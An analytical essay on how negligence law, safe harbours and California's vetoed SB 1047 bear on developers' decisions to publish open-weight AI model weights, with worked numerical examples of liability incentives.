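In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed a way to make American companies publish more model weights. It based the proposal on the premise that these companies release weights voluntarily and only occasionally, so builders cannot plan around the releases. Meta's conduct supports this. In August it promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, but took 66 days. When it launched version 1.3 in September, it had not decided whether to publish that model's weights.

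Leading developers have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that they can cooperate against security threats such as the theft and distillation of their models. Under the think tank's proposal, any company that used this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

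Antitrust law seems to discourage some cooperation on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Lawfare suggests they may have feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention. If so, legal uncertainty discouraged useful work, although antitrust law has nothing to do with catastrophic harm.

The trade would work only if companies valued the protection more than the sales and secrecy they would give up. The trade might help with distillation, because companies could cooperate against rivals that distil their newest closed models, but they would have to accept that anyone could distil the models they published. A company that cared little about cooperating could decline the offer.

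Regular releases might also do less to win back builders than the proposal assumes. The Manhattan Institute blames the unpredictability of American releases for much of the popularity of Chinese models, but it also says Chinese models succeed largely on price. Meta was still publishing Llama models when Qwen overtook them, and Chinese releases are not guaranteed either. The independent evaluation would add some uncertainty, because a model that failed it would miss its release date. But the developer would learn the result before publishing, whereas under a general duty of reasonable care it might not know whether it had met the duty until a court ruled after something had gone wrong.

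## How a vague legal standard changes the decision to release

A vague duty of care can lead a developer to withhold a model that would do far more good than harm, even if the developer has taken every sensible precaution. It can also stop a release that should be stopped, or leave a developer taking too little care. The outcome depends on how far extra care lowers the chance of losing in court, and on how much of the model's benefit goes to people other than its developer.

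Brooks (2024), then head of public policy at the image-generator company Stability AI, gave the critics' view in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*. He argued that only a jury at trial would decide what a word like "reasonable" meant, and that few if any developers would publish weights under that threat. The Accountable AI newsletter's *SB 1047* replied that reasonable care is a flexible standard, which doesn't require developers to guarantee safety or take every conceivable precaution. Both descriptions of the law are accurate, and the disagreement is about how developers would respond to it.

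### A negligence claim, step by step

Suppose a criminal downloads a model, fine-tunes away its refusals and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. If the family sues the developer for negligence, they must prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty is usually the easiest element to establish. Lawfare explains that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. But judges can rule that some kinds of conduct carry no duty. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of car dealers, who don't have to check that their customers have driving licences. He thinks it is unclear how much liability developers should face for misuse they could foresee, but he rejects the view of some in the industry that developers should face none.

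The best-known test for breach comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who in 1947 had to decide whether a company was careless to leave a barge unattended. Under his formula, a defendant is negligent if it skips a precaution for which

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose extra testing would cost $300,000 and reduce the chance of a $500 million attack from 0.3% to 0.2%. The testing would lower expected harm by $500,000, which is more than it costs, so skipping it would be negligent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that scholars disagree about whether this formula captures what negligence means, and courts seldom put numbers into it.

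Nobody has reliable figures for how often criminals will misuse a new model once its weights are published, and Ramakrishnan points out that people may discover the best ways to bring out its abilities only after release. A court should judge the developer by what it could have known when it released the model, but the jurors will know that an attack happened.

The burden, B, is just as uncertain. Because users can remove refusals, a court might give a developer little credit for training the model to refuse. It might expect measures that still work after the weights are published, such as filtering the training data, or tests on a version without refusals, like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. If none of these would have worked, the only remaining precaution was to withhold the weights, and B is the whole value of the release.

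In an established trade, a court can also look at what competent people normally do. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes an English rule under which a professional is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion accepts the practice. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), American courts ask what is reasonable and not merely what is common, so voluntary standards from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology may influence them.

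Open-weight developers have few shared practices to cite. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) found no consensus on how to manage the risks of open-weight models and no risk thresholds written specifically for them. Their framework, which the Chinese developer Z.ai helped write, recommends stricter limits before release for open models than for closed ones. Either side in a lawsuit could cite it, depending on whether the developer had followed it.

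### Who caused the harm

Causation is hard to prove if the criminal could have used another open model of similar ability, because the attack would then probably have happened anyway. The developer of the strongest open model is therefore more exposed to liability than developers that later publish weaker models. The family may also struggle to prove which model the criminal used, because the developer has no records of how people use its open model.

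The developer could argue that the criminal, not the company, caused the death. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that the developer would then have to identify the user, prove that they had defeated the safeguards, and possibly show that the safeguards were adequate. Without records, an open-weight developer would struggle to prove the first two. The defence might fail even with this proof, because the Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, accepts that a person can be negligent by foreseeably enabling someone else's misconduct. A developer that trained its model to refuse to help hackers would struggle to argue that it had not foreseen hacking.

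Careless modification is different from crime. Ramakrishnan describes a university that obtains a model's weights and fine-tunes them badly for diagnosing rare diseases. If a patient receives a wrong diagnosis, the university may owe compensation, but the original developer should not owe any unless it had reason to expect carelessness. The developer of a public model doesn't know most of those who fine-tune it, so a court would have to decide what the developer should have expected of people in general.

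The patient's death clearly counts as damage. If the attack had only cost the hospital money, the hospital might have recovered little or nothing in negligence, because courts restrict claims for purely economic loss. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that most American courts also reduce damages by the plaintiff's share of the fault. If the hospital sued over damaged equipment, it might recover less because it had ignored a security update.

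### Too much care or too little

*Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) showed that uncertainty about a legal standard can make people either more or less careful. An earlier working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), gives the mathematics.

Let x measure how risky a developer's conduct is. More risk brings the developer a larger gain, G(x), but causes more expected harm to others, H(x). F(x) is the chance that a court will decide x was too risky. If a negligent developer must pay for all the harm, its expected profit is

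G(x) − F(x)H(x)

Now take x*, the level of risk that is best for society. At that level, the gain from a little more risk exactly equals the extra harm. If the developer takes slightly more risk than x*, its expected profit changes at the rate

[1 − F(x*)]H′(x*) − F′(x*)H(x*)

where the marks (′) mean rates of change. The first term is positive because the developer may escape liability, and so expects to pay for only part of the extra harm. The second is subtracted because more risk also raises the chance of having to pay for everything. The developer will take too little care if the first term is larger and too much if the second is.

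Suppose one more precaution would reduce expected harm from $10 million to $9 million. It is worthwhile for society if it costs less than $1 million. If it also reduces the developer's chance of losing in court from 50% to 49%, the developer's expected liability falls from $5 million to $4.41 million. The developer saves only $590,000, so it would refuse to spend $800,000 on the precaution, even though society would benefit. If the chance of losing falls to 40% instead, expected liability falls to $3.6 million. The developer then saves $1.4 million, so it would spend $1.2 million on a precaution worth only $1 million to society.

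Calfee and Craswell found that defendants can take too much care even when courts are equally likely to err in either direction. The rule for damages also matters. If negligent defendants pay only for the extra harm their carelessness caused, uncertainty can lead them to take too little care, but not too much. But courts sometimes make a negligent defendant pay for the whole accident, especially when carelessness only raised the chance of it, as with a cyberattack that might have happened anyway.

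In the model, a developer can adjust risk gradually, but publication is mostly a yes-or-no choice. If juries blame developers simply for publishing, extra testing will hardly change the chance of losing a lawsuit. Withholding the weights is then the only reliable protection, and developers who publish anyway have little legal reason to test more. A vague duty could therefore lead developers to publish less often and with less care.

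Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* explains why uncertainty may affect the decision to publish more than it affects how much care a developer takes. A company already taking the best amount of care gains very little by adjusting it slightly, but the greater chance of punishment directly reduces its profit. A developer can avoid that loss by not publishing. The same reasoning helps explain why large companies sometimes accept less favourable rules if they are clear. In a 2017 summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Baker and Raskolnikov add that uncertainty harms companies when authorities are more likely to pursue larger violations, so the effect depends partly on how officials choose their cases.

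### Rules and standards

Lawmakers can specify in advance what people must do, or leave a court to decide after people have acted. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, calls the first kind of law a rule and the second a standard. A law requiring a particular biological-weapons test before release would be a rule, while a duty of reasonable care is a standard. Rules usually take more work to write, because lawmakers must gather the information in advance. Standards take more work to apply, because everyone subject to them must predict what a court will require, and the court must then decide.

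Rules are most useful for common activities such as driving, where millions of people benefit from knowing the speed limit. Large open-weight releases are rare and differ greatly, which favours a standard. Nearly every model of 2026 might fail a test that lawmakers designed for the models of 2024. But thousands of builders may depend on a single release, so a wrong guess about the law can harm many of them.

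Courts often make a legal standard clearer over time as they decide more cases. Fathom, an organisation that works on AI governance, doubts that this will happen with AI. By the time a jury decides whether a company's tests were reasonable, developers may be using completely different ones, and they will learn little from the verdict about what to do next.

### The same duty applied to two models

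Suppose a release is worth $8 million to its developer and $100 million to society, including the developer's share. The developer spends $2 million on care, which leaves $10 million of expected harm to other people. Subtracting the care and the harm leaves society with a gain of $88 million.

If the developer is sure that its care meets the legal standard, it expects to make $6 million and publishes. If harm occurs, though, a court might still find it negligent. With a chance p of that finding, its expected profit in millions of dollars is:

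8 − 2 − 10p

At p = 60%, the developer breaks even. At p = 70%, it expects to lose $1 million, so it withholds the weights, and society loses a release worth $88 million even though the developer took suitable care.

Now suppose lawmakers offer a safe harbour, which protects the developer from liability if it runs a particular test costing $3 million. The developer then expects to make $3 million, so it publishes. The test reduces society's gain to $85 million, but society would gain nothing if the developer didn't publish.

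The second model differs only in its expected harm, which is $150 million. The vague duty, rather than the safe harbour, now gives the right result.

| Expected harm | Legal position | Developer's expected profit if it publishes | Decision | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Care surely suffices | $6 million | Publish | $88 million |
| $10 million | 60% chance of a negligence finding | $0 | Either | $88 million if published |
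| $10 million | 70% chance of a negligence finding | −$1 million | Withhold | $0 |
| $10 million | Safe harbour | $3 million | Publish | $85 million |
| $150 million | 70% chance of a negligence finding | −$99 million | Withhold | $0 |
| $150 million | Safe harbour | $3 million | Publish | −$55 million |

Even a 5% chance of a negligence finding would stop the release of the second model. Vagueness does little harm when a model is this dangerous, because a clear and accurate standard would also stop its release.

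Hand's formula gives sensible answers for both models if the court counts everyone's benefits. Withholding the first model would sacrifice $98 million of benefit to avoid $10 million of harm, so publishing it is not negligent, while publishing the second is. But if the court counted only the developer's $6 million, publishing even the first model would be negligent. So a developer that can't predict whose benefits a court will count can't apply the formula reliably, even if it knows all the numbers.

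### Benefits the developer cannot keep

The first model's developer keeps only 8% of the benefit, so liability easily deters it from releasing. At a 70% chance of a negligence finding, it withholds any model with more than about $8.6 million of expected harm, although society would gain from models with up to $98 million. At a 5% chance, it releases models with up to $120 million of expected harm, including some that leave society worse off.

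This gap is also an argument against strict liability, which would make a developer pay for the harm however careful it had been. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* recommends applying the strict liability rule courts already use for unusually dangerous activities. That rule would end disputes over reasonable care, but the developer of the first model would expect to lose $4 million by releasing it, and so would withhold it.

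The legal scholar Gabriel Weil also favours strict liability, so that developers bear the risks they create, and would have governments subsidise the wider benefits separately. Ramakrishnan doubts that governments could subsidise those benefits precisely enough, because a general-purpose model has so many uses. He prefers negligence because it lets courts consider benefits to others when they judge whether a release was justified.

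### Developers with little to lose

The example also assumes that the developer can pay the damages. Suppose the second model's $150 million of expected harm comes from a 1.5% chance of a $10 billion disaster. A startup with $50 million in assets cannot lose more than that. Even if a court were certain to find it negligent, its expected loss would be $750,000, and it would publish to make $5.25 million. Liability could therefore deter Meta from publishing a dangerous model without deterring a small company that has the same model.

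Ramakrishnan argues that negligence deals with this problem better than strict liability, because a company can avoid bankruptcy by being careful. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets might cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose from three safety programmes. The other figures here follow from his.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's total expected cost under strict liability | Society's total expected cost |
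|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme because it is cheapest for the company. Under negligence, the developer chooses the advanced programme if it is certain to satisfy a court, because its total cost to the developer is then only $50 million. Ramakrishnan says negligence also gives a significant incentive to choose the comprehensive programme, but on his figures, avoiding bankruptcy is worth at most $50 million to the developer, too little to justify spending an extra $190 million. Uncertainty weakens the incentive further. If the advanced programme has more than a 40% chance of failing to satisfy the court, the developer goes back to the basic one.

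Insurance can help if insurers charge more for dangerous models and the law requires every developer to buy cover. But Ramakrishnan notes that the wide range of possible misuse makes the risk hard to insure. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* warns that compensation for a million deaths would exceed what any plausible policy would pay and bankrupt the developer.

### Legal fees, reputation and the closed alternative

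Legal fees make a cautious developer more likely to withhold its model. If the first model's developer expects to spend $2 million on legal defence whether it wins or loses, it breaks even at a 40% chance of a negligence finding instead of 60%. Judges can reduce this cost by dismissing weak cases early, which Ramakrishnan thinks they should often do when a model has wide benefits.

A lawsuit can also expose embarrassing decisions. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that companies fear the damage to their reputation more than the payments.

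The most important omission for open AI is that a developer can sell access and keep the weights private. Suppose this would earn the first developer $7 million for the same $2 million of care, and cause only $2 million of expected harm because the company can monitor users. If p is the same for both kinds of release, the expected profits in millions of dollars are:

- **Publishing the weights:** 6 − 10p
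- **Selling access:** 5 − 2p

Selling access is more profitable than releasing the weights once p is above 12.5%. A duty far too weak to make the developer abandon the model could therefore still lead it to keep the weights private. This supports the critics' claim more strongly than the original example does.

The chance of losing in court may differ, though. A company that sells access has more ways to prevent misuse, so a jury may expect more from it. It also keeps records that a plaintiff can use. These differences could narrow the gap or reverse it, particularly if victims cannot prove which open model an attacker used.

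### When a safe harbour helps

A safe harbour lets a developer know its costs before it publishes. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating dangers, because a plaintiff can use what they find against them. A safe harbour that protects developers who test their models gives them less reason to avoid finding dangers.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that private bodies certify developers, which would then be protected from tort claims over misuse by their users. The protection would not cover breaches of statutes such as consumer-protection laws. In a weaker version of the proposal, courts would presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless a plaintiff proved otherwise.

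The main objection to a safe harbour is that a developer has no legal reason to do more than it requires, even if the developer knows of a danger that the test misses. In the example, the safe harbour fails for the second model because the developer only has to run a test, not pass it. Requiring a good result would help if the test could distinguish the two models.

A presumption of reasonable care can lead the two developers to different decisions even when the test can't distinguish between them. Suppose the $3 million test reduces the chance of a negligence finding from 70% to 20%. The first developer expects to make $1 million and publishes its weights, while the second expects to lose $27 million and withholds its own. The presumption has this effect only if the second developer can assess the danger itself and has enough assets to fear the judgment.

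How much risk to accept from a full safe harbour depends on the rule it replaces. If vague liability would stop the release of both kinds of model, society gains from a safe harbour that lets developers release both, as long as no more than about 61% are the dangerous kind. If each dangerous model had $5 billion of expected harm, that limit would fall to 1.7%. People who disagree about the chance of catastrophe can therefore reasonably disagree about safe harbours.

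### Duties for base developers and fine-tuners

Lawmakers can also decide whose conduct to regulate. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to study a base developer and a specialist who adapts the developer's model. It builds on *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), which models how the two might divide the work and revenue.

In the simplest version, the base developer first raises the model's safety to some level at its own expense. The specialist can then raise it further. Customers pay more for safer products, and the companies share the revenue. Each company's cost rises with the square of the improvement it makes, so dividing the work costs less overall.

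The table uses the values from two of the paper's examples and assumes that the companies split revenue equally.

| Minimum safety required by law | Safety after the base developer's work | Final safety | Base developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 from the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 0.5 from the base developer, 1 from the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

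In the second row, the base developer does no safety work because it knows the law will force the specialist to do it. The product is slightly less safe than it would be without the law. In the third row, both companies must do more safety work, and they make more money because customers pay for the extra safety. Neither could have relied on the other to do this without a binding rule.

This is a reason for caution about proposals, such as Howard's, to regulate only those who deploy a model. It is weaker evidence about whether a developer will publish weights. Laufer and colleagues assume that the companies know exactly what the law requires and share revenue, but the developer of a free model often receives nothing from those who adapt it. Their analysis also leaves out criminals, who would ignore the minimum, and the choice between publishing weights and selling access.

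### Liability without a new law

American developers are already liable for negligence, although critics of a statutory duty of care often compare it with having no liability. Lawfare points out that the general duty of care applies to developing, storing and releasing models, even if legislators do nothing. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls tort liability "ambient" because it is in the background unless a law removes it. Each state has its own tort law, so a developer that publishes weights nationwide may face many versions of the same uncertain duty.

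Lawsuits are already testing how negligence law applies to chatbots. Ramakrishnan cites a case against Character.AI that a federal court in Florida allowed to proceed in 2025. The companies agreed to settle it and four related cases in January 2026. A settlement may compensate the family, but it leaves other developers without a final ruling on what the companies should have done.

A statute could reduce this uncertainty by listing precautions that courts must accept or consider. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) suggests that even voluntary official guidance might affect how courts judge reasonable care. In the first example, a law that cut the chance of a negligence finding from 70% to 50% would turn the developer's expected loss of $1 million into an expected profit of $1 million, so the developer would publish.

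But a statute that merely repeated the phrase "reasonable care" would not make the duty clearer, and it could add penalties or let a public official sue before anyone had been hurt. It could also cover economic losses that negligence law usually leaves out. Unless the statute replaced the existing duty, developers would have to satisfy both.

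## California's SB 1047 and the dispute over open models

SB 1047 would have required developers of very expensive AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. According to Bustamante, the state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May and the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 in August, and the Senate then approved the amended version 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, so nobody can observe how developers would have behaved under it. But its text is a detailed example of the kind of duty that critics say would end open-weight releases, though some of their objections were to wording that legislators later changed.

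The bill's sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, two groups that campaign on AI risks. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the state Chamber of Commerce and many trade associations among the opponents. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* also names Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents. Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, and they adopted many of the changes Anthropic wanted.

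### Which models the bill covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the enrolled version sent to the governor, covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which would have risen with inflation, so it could not have extended the law to cheaper models.

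The bill would not have covered the leading open-weight model of the time. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest Llama 3.1, less than half the bill's threshold of 10²⁶, though Meta's next generation could easily exceed it, according to Understanding AI. Even DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026, took about a tenth of the threshold. The dispute was mainly about future models from companies with budgets like Meta's.

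A "covered model derivative" was a copy of a covered model, whether unmodified, modified without fine-tuning, fine-tuned with too little computation to count as a new model, or combined with other software. A quantized version would therefore be a derivative, but a student model trained only on a covered model's outputs would not, because it is not a copy.

The bill placed duties on the "developer", meaning whoever trained a covered model or did enough fine-tuning to create a new one. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, told Wiener in a letter that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists this claim as a misreading, and the bill's text supports Brookings. The original developer had to consider derivatives, but people who made only small modifications had no safety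 duties.

The firm also argued that many startups would reach the $100 million threshold, because several had raised more than that for training. But a company's total funding is a poor guide to the computing cost of one model. Arcee's whole Trinity project, for example, cost about $20 million.

### What a developer had to do

The duties were meant to prevent "critical harm", which the bill defined as any of the following:

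- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
- the same amount of harm from a model acting with little human oversight, if its conduct would be a serious crime for a person;
- other harms to public safety of comparable severity.

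A covered model or derivative had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. The bill did not define this phrase, which Mowshowitz takes to mean a significant contribution that made a difference to the outcome. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the August text, says judges would often ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it from theft, create a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for dangers, including any that might appear after someone modified the model. The developer had to follow the protocol and publish it, with redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety.

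The bill required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Developers also had to take reasonable care to install appropriate safeguards and to make harmful actions traceable to the model. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, it also required an annual independent audit.

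The shutdown duty covered only models and derivatives that the developer controlled. Meta, for example, would have needed the ability to shut down a model running on its own computers, but not a copy that someone else had downloaded.

California's attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. The court could impose a fine only if the violation caused death, injury or property loss, or was an imminent threat to public safety. The fine could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The attorney general could also seek damages, punitive damages and a court order.

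Brookings says the final amendments allowed a lawsuit only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent. The enrolled text is broader, because it places such a condition on fines but not on court orders. The attorney general could therefore have asked a court to stop a release before anyone was hurt. This power would have mattered more for open weights than for a closed model, because an order issued after publication could not recover the downloaded copies.

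### What the amendments changed

Legislators amended the bill repeatedly between March and August 2024, so criticism that was accurate in June could be outdated by September. The table compares some earlier provisions with the enrolled text.

| Subject | Earlier version | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Provide "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Take reasonable care |
| Covered models | Over 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million |
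| Fine-tuning that creates a new covered model | 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at any cost | The same number of operations and over $10 million |
| Shutdown | Any covered model, and derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
| Link to the harm | Model caused or "enabled" it | Model caused or "materially enabled" it |
| False statements to the state | Perjury, a crime | Civil liability |
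| Fines | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | A nine-member board, including one person from the open-source community |

The bill's phrase "reasonable assurance" caused much of the early alarm, although the bill stated that it did not mean full or practical certainty. Some critics said that developers would have to prove that no use of a model could ever cause a catastrophe, which researchers at Caltech called virtually impossible. Andreessen Horowitz acknowledged that the bill did not require full certainty but objected that it never said how much was enough.

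The August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard courts have applied for centuries. Brookings expected the change to lead to less rigorous safety work but more legal certainty. It resolved the complaint that developers had to guarantee safety, but courts had never applied the standard to published model weights.

An earlier provision would have exempted developers from most duties if they could show that a model had no hazardous abilities. They had to decide this before training, when there was no model to test, which the Chamber of Commerce called a catch-22. The Assembly committee agreed that the rule was confusing and removed the exemption. This resolved the contradiction, but developers would then have had to meet every requirement even for covered models that later proved harmless.

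Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, warned in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that developers could go to prison over their safety statements. Wiener replied that an honest mistake or a wrong prediction is not perjury, which requires knowingly making a false statement. Brookings agrees and adds that prosecutors seldom bring perjury charges. Legislators removed the perjury penalty anyway, so this objection does not apply to the enrolled text.

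Critics of the shutdown duty had a better case than their opponents often acknowledged. In early June, the bill limited the duty to computers controlled by the developer or a computing provider. The Assembly committee then rewrote the definition to reassure open-source developers, but the new wording listed "a covered model" without specifying who had to control it. Andreessen Horowitz was reading that wording literally when it complained on August 2 that the duty applied to models outside the developer's control. Mowshowitz calls the claim that the shutdown rule would ban open source a misunderstanding or fabrication. That is fair for the enrolled text, which specified who had to control the model, but too harsh for the committee's July version.

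### A stranger modifies a published model

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing to train a covered model, tests it and publishes the weights. A stranger then spends $50,000 fine-tuning a copy to attack electricity networks and uses it to cause a blackout that does $600 million in damage. At the chip prices assumed earlier, $50,000 pays for about 3.6 × 10²² operations, roughly a thousandth of the number needed to create a new covered model.

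The stranger has committed crimes and owes the victims damages under ordinary law, but has no duties under SB 1047 because the fine-tune is far too small. People who fine-tuned the same model for honest purposes have no duties under the bill either. The original developer does not have to shut down the stranger's copy.

A developer's liability would have depended on what it did before publishing. Its tests had to account for "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. A developer would have had a weak defence if it had only checked whether the original model refused harmful requests, and a much better one if it had also fine-tuned the model to find the worst it could do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

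If the attorney general won, the developer could be fined up to $20 million for a first violation. The damages could be far larger, and the enrolled text doesn't specify who would receive them. Victims could also sue for negligence themselves, because the bill left existing law in place. The bill voided any licence terms that would shift the developer's liability under the bill to people who downloaded the model.

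The enrolled text has a drafting flaw. Read literally, it counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude the stranger's version. The June text had no dollar figure there, so someone probably copied the amount by mistake from the definition of a new covered model. Mowshowitz and the section-by-section summary both treat cheaper fine-tunes as derivatives.

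The flaw would probably not protect the developer from liability. The duty to test for modifications does not depend on the definition of a derivative. The attorney general could also argue that publishing the original model materially enabled the attack, or that the stranger had combined a copy with other software, which would make it a derivative under another part of the definition. The bill required courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes.

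A court would still have to decide, among other things, whether the risk was unreasonable when the developer published the model. Understanding AI doubted that a company could safely rely on arguing that its model did more good than harm, for example by helping defenders find security flaws. Mowshowitz says that reasonable care includes weighing costs and benefits. Ordinary negligence law supports him, but the bill did not list a model's benefits among the factors for judging a developer's care.

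A second question is whether the developer took enough care. The bill required the court to consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how thoroughly the developer investigated the risks. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could do well on all of them and still lose the case.

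The bill also left unclear whether a developer that tested carefully but missed the danger would break the law by releasing its model. The developer could argue that it had done everything a sensible company would do. But the attorney general could reply that the release was still illegal, because the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk did not mention reasonable care.

The court would also have to decide whether the model materially enabled the blackout. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from a source other than a covered model or its derivatives. If the attacker could have got the same instructions from Llama 3.1, which was too small for the bill to cover, the developer might escape liability. The exclusion would not apply if the only other source was another covered model. It also would not apply if the published model had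 carried out the attack itself, because the exclusion covered only harm from information.

To obtain a fine, the attorney general would also have to show that the developer's violation caused the damage. A missed audit would probably not meet that requirement, but a failure to test for modifications might, if proper tests would have led the developer to add safeguards or withhold the weights.

### Liability for other people's changes

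Critics objected most strongly to holding developers responsible for changes they could not prevent. The Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should fall on the user who intended the harm. Howard gave the example of Dolphin, the derivative of Alibaba's Qwen 2. At the time, Wiener proposed that the original developer would stop being responsible for a model only once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the computation used to train it originally. Dolphin's makers had used about 0.03%, so under such a rule Alibaba would have been responsible for Dolphin's answers.

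Wiener replied in an open letter that open-source developers would have to test for a few extremely hazardous abilities and, if they found any, install reasonable safeguards. Howard answered that a developer can put safeguards in a running system but not in a published model. This is largely true of safeguards such as refusals and filters, but less true of removing dangerous material from the training data.

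The Assembly committee conceded much of Howard's point. Its replacement for the 25% rule, a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, was still almost a third of the computation needed for the smallest covered model. The committee wrote that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against that much fine-tuning. It noted that, according to OpenAI, a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. Leaked figures suggested that GPT-4 had trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many.

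To solve this, the committee let regulators adjust the threshold from 2027 as they learned how much fine-tuning could make a safe model dangerous. The August amendments then added a fixed $10 million minimum, which protected small builders from ever becoming responsible under the bill. It also prevented regulators from ever transferring responsibility for a dangerous fine-tune costing less than that away from the original developer. This was a mixed result for the critics' argument, because the bill spared those who build on open models by leaving the burden on the developers who supply them.

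The original developer could have remained responsible for a model even after someone else spent well over $10 million fine-tuning it. Responsibility would have shifted only if the fine-tuner passed both thresholds, $10 million and 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Understanding AI estimated in 2024 that 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million, so 3 × 10²⁵ would have cost about $30 million. At those prices, a fine-tuner who spent $20 million would have passed only the first threshold. This gives some support to Brooks, who objected that developers would have to protect their models against $10 million of modification by sophisticated attackers.

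Brooks also said that the bill required developers to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse a model in this way, but the text contained no such requirement. A developer was liable only if it broke one of the bill's rules, so a stranger's attack alone did not make it liable. Brooks also objected to the duty to trace harmful actions to a model, which he thought would require surveillance of users. The enrolled text required only reasonable care, and only as far as tracing was reasonably possible. A court could accept that a developer can do little to trace a model running on someone else's computer.

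Mowshowitz argues that these limits leave open developers little to complain about. In his view, a developer is safe from liability if an attacker could have done the same harm by other means, and should not have published the model if the attack was possible only because the developer had been careless. He accepts that startups and academics might then lose access to some models.

His argument works if courts judge every case correctly, but a company deciding whether to publish has to consider the chance that a court will get it wrong. Brookings acknowledges that the bill would make open releases harder if juries found it unreasonable to publish a dangerous model without restrictions. Brookings considers this possible because people had removed the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

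### Whether the duty was too vague

Ng worried most that a prosecutor might persuade a jury years later that precautions which had seemed sensible at the time were not "reasonable". He pointed out that even leading researchers disagreed about how to protect a model against misuse. In July 2024, he told an audience that he would struggle to know how to comply. Andreessen Horowitz expected court decisions to clarify the law over time, but predicted a chilling effect in the meantime.

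Supporters replied that developers already owed reasonable care under existing law, and that the bill made this duty clearer. A careful company could show a court its written protocol as evidence, and could see from the factors what the court would consider. From 2027 the state agency would also have published yearly guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. But developers could have faced fines for harm from January 1, 2026, up to a year before the first guidance was due.

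A company might reasonably expect to pay more under SB 1047 even if its basic duty stayed the same. Mowshowitz replies to the bill's critics that it changes little if existing law already forbids a careless release, and that it allows the release if existing law does. This overlooks the enforcement powers the bill added. The attorney general could sue without waiting for a victim to do so, seek fines on top of damages, and ask a court for an order before any harm occurred. Andreessen Horowitz also pointed out that tort law often bars claims for purely financial losses between parties to a contract, while the bill listed damages without any such limit.

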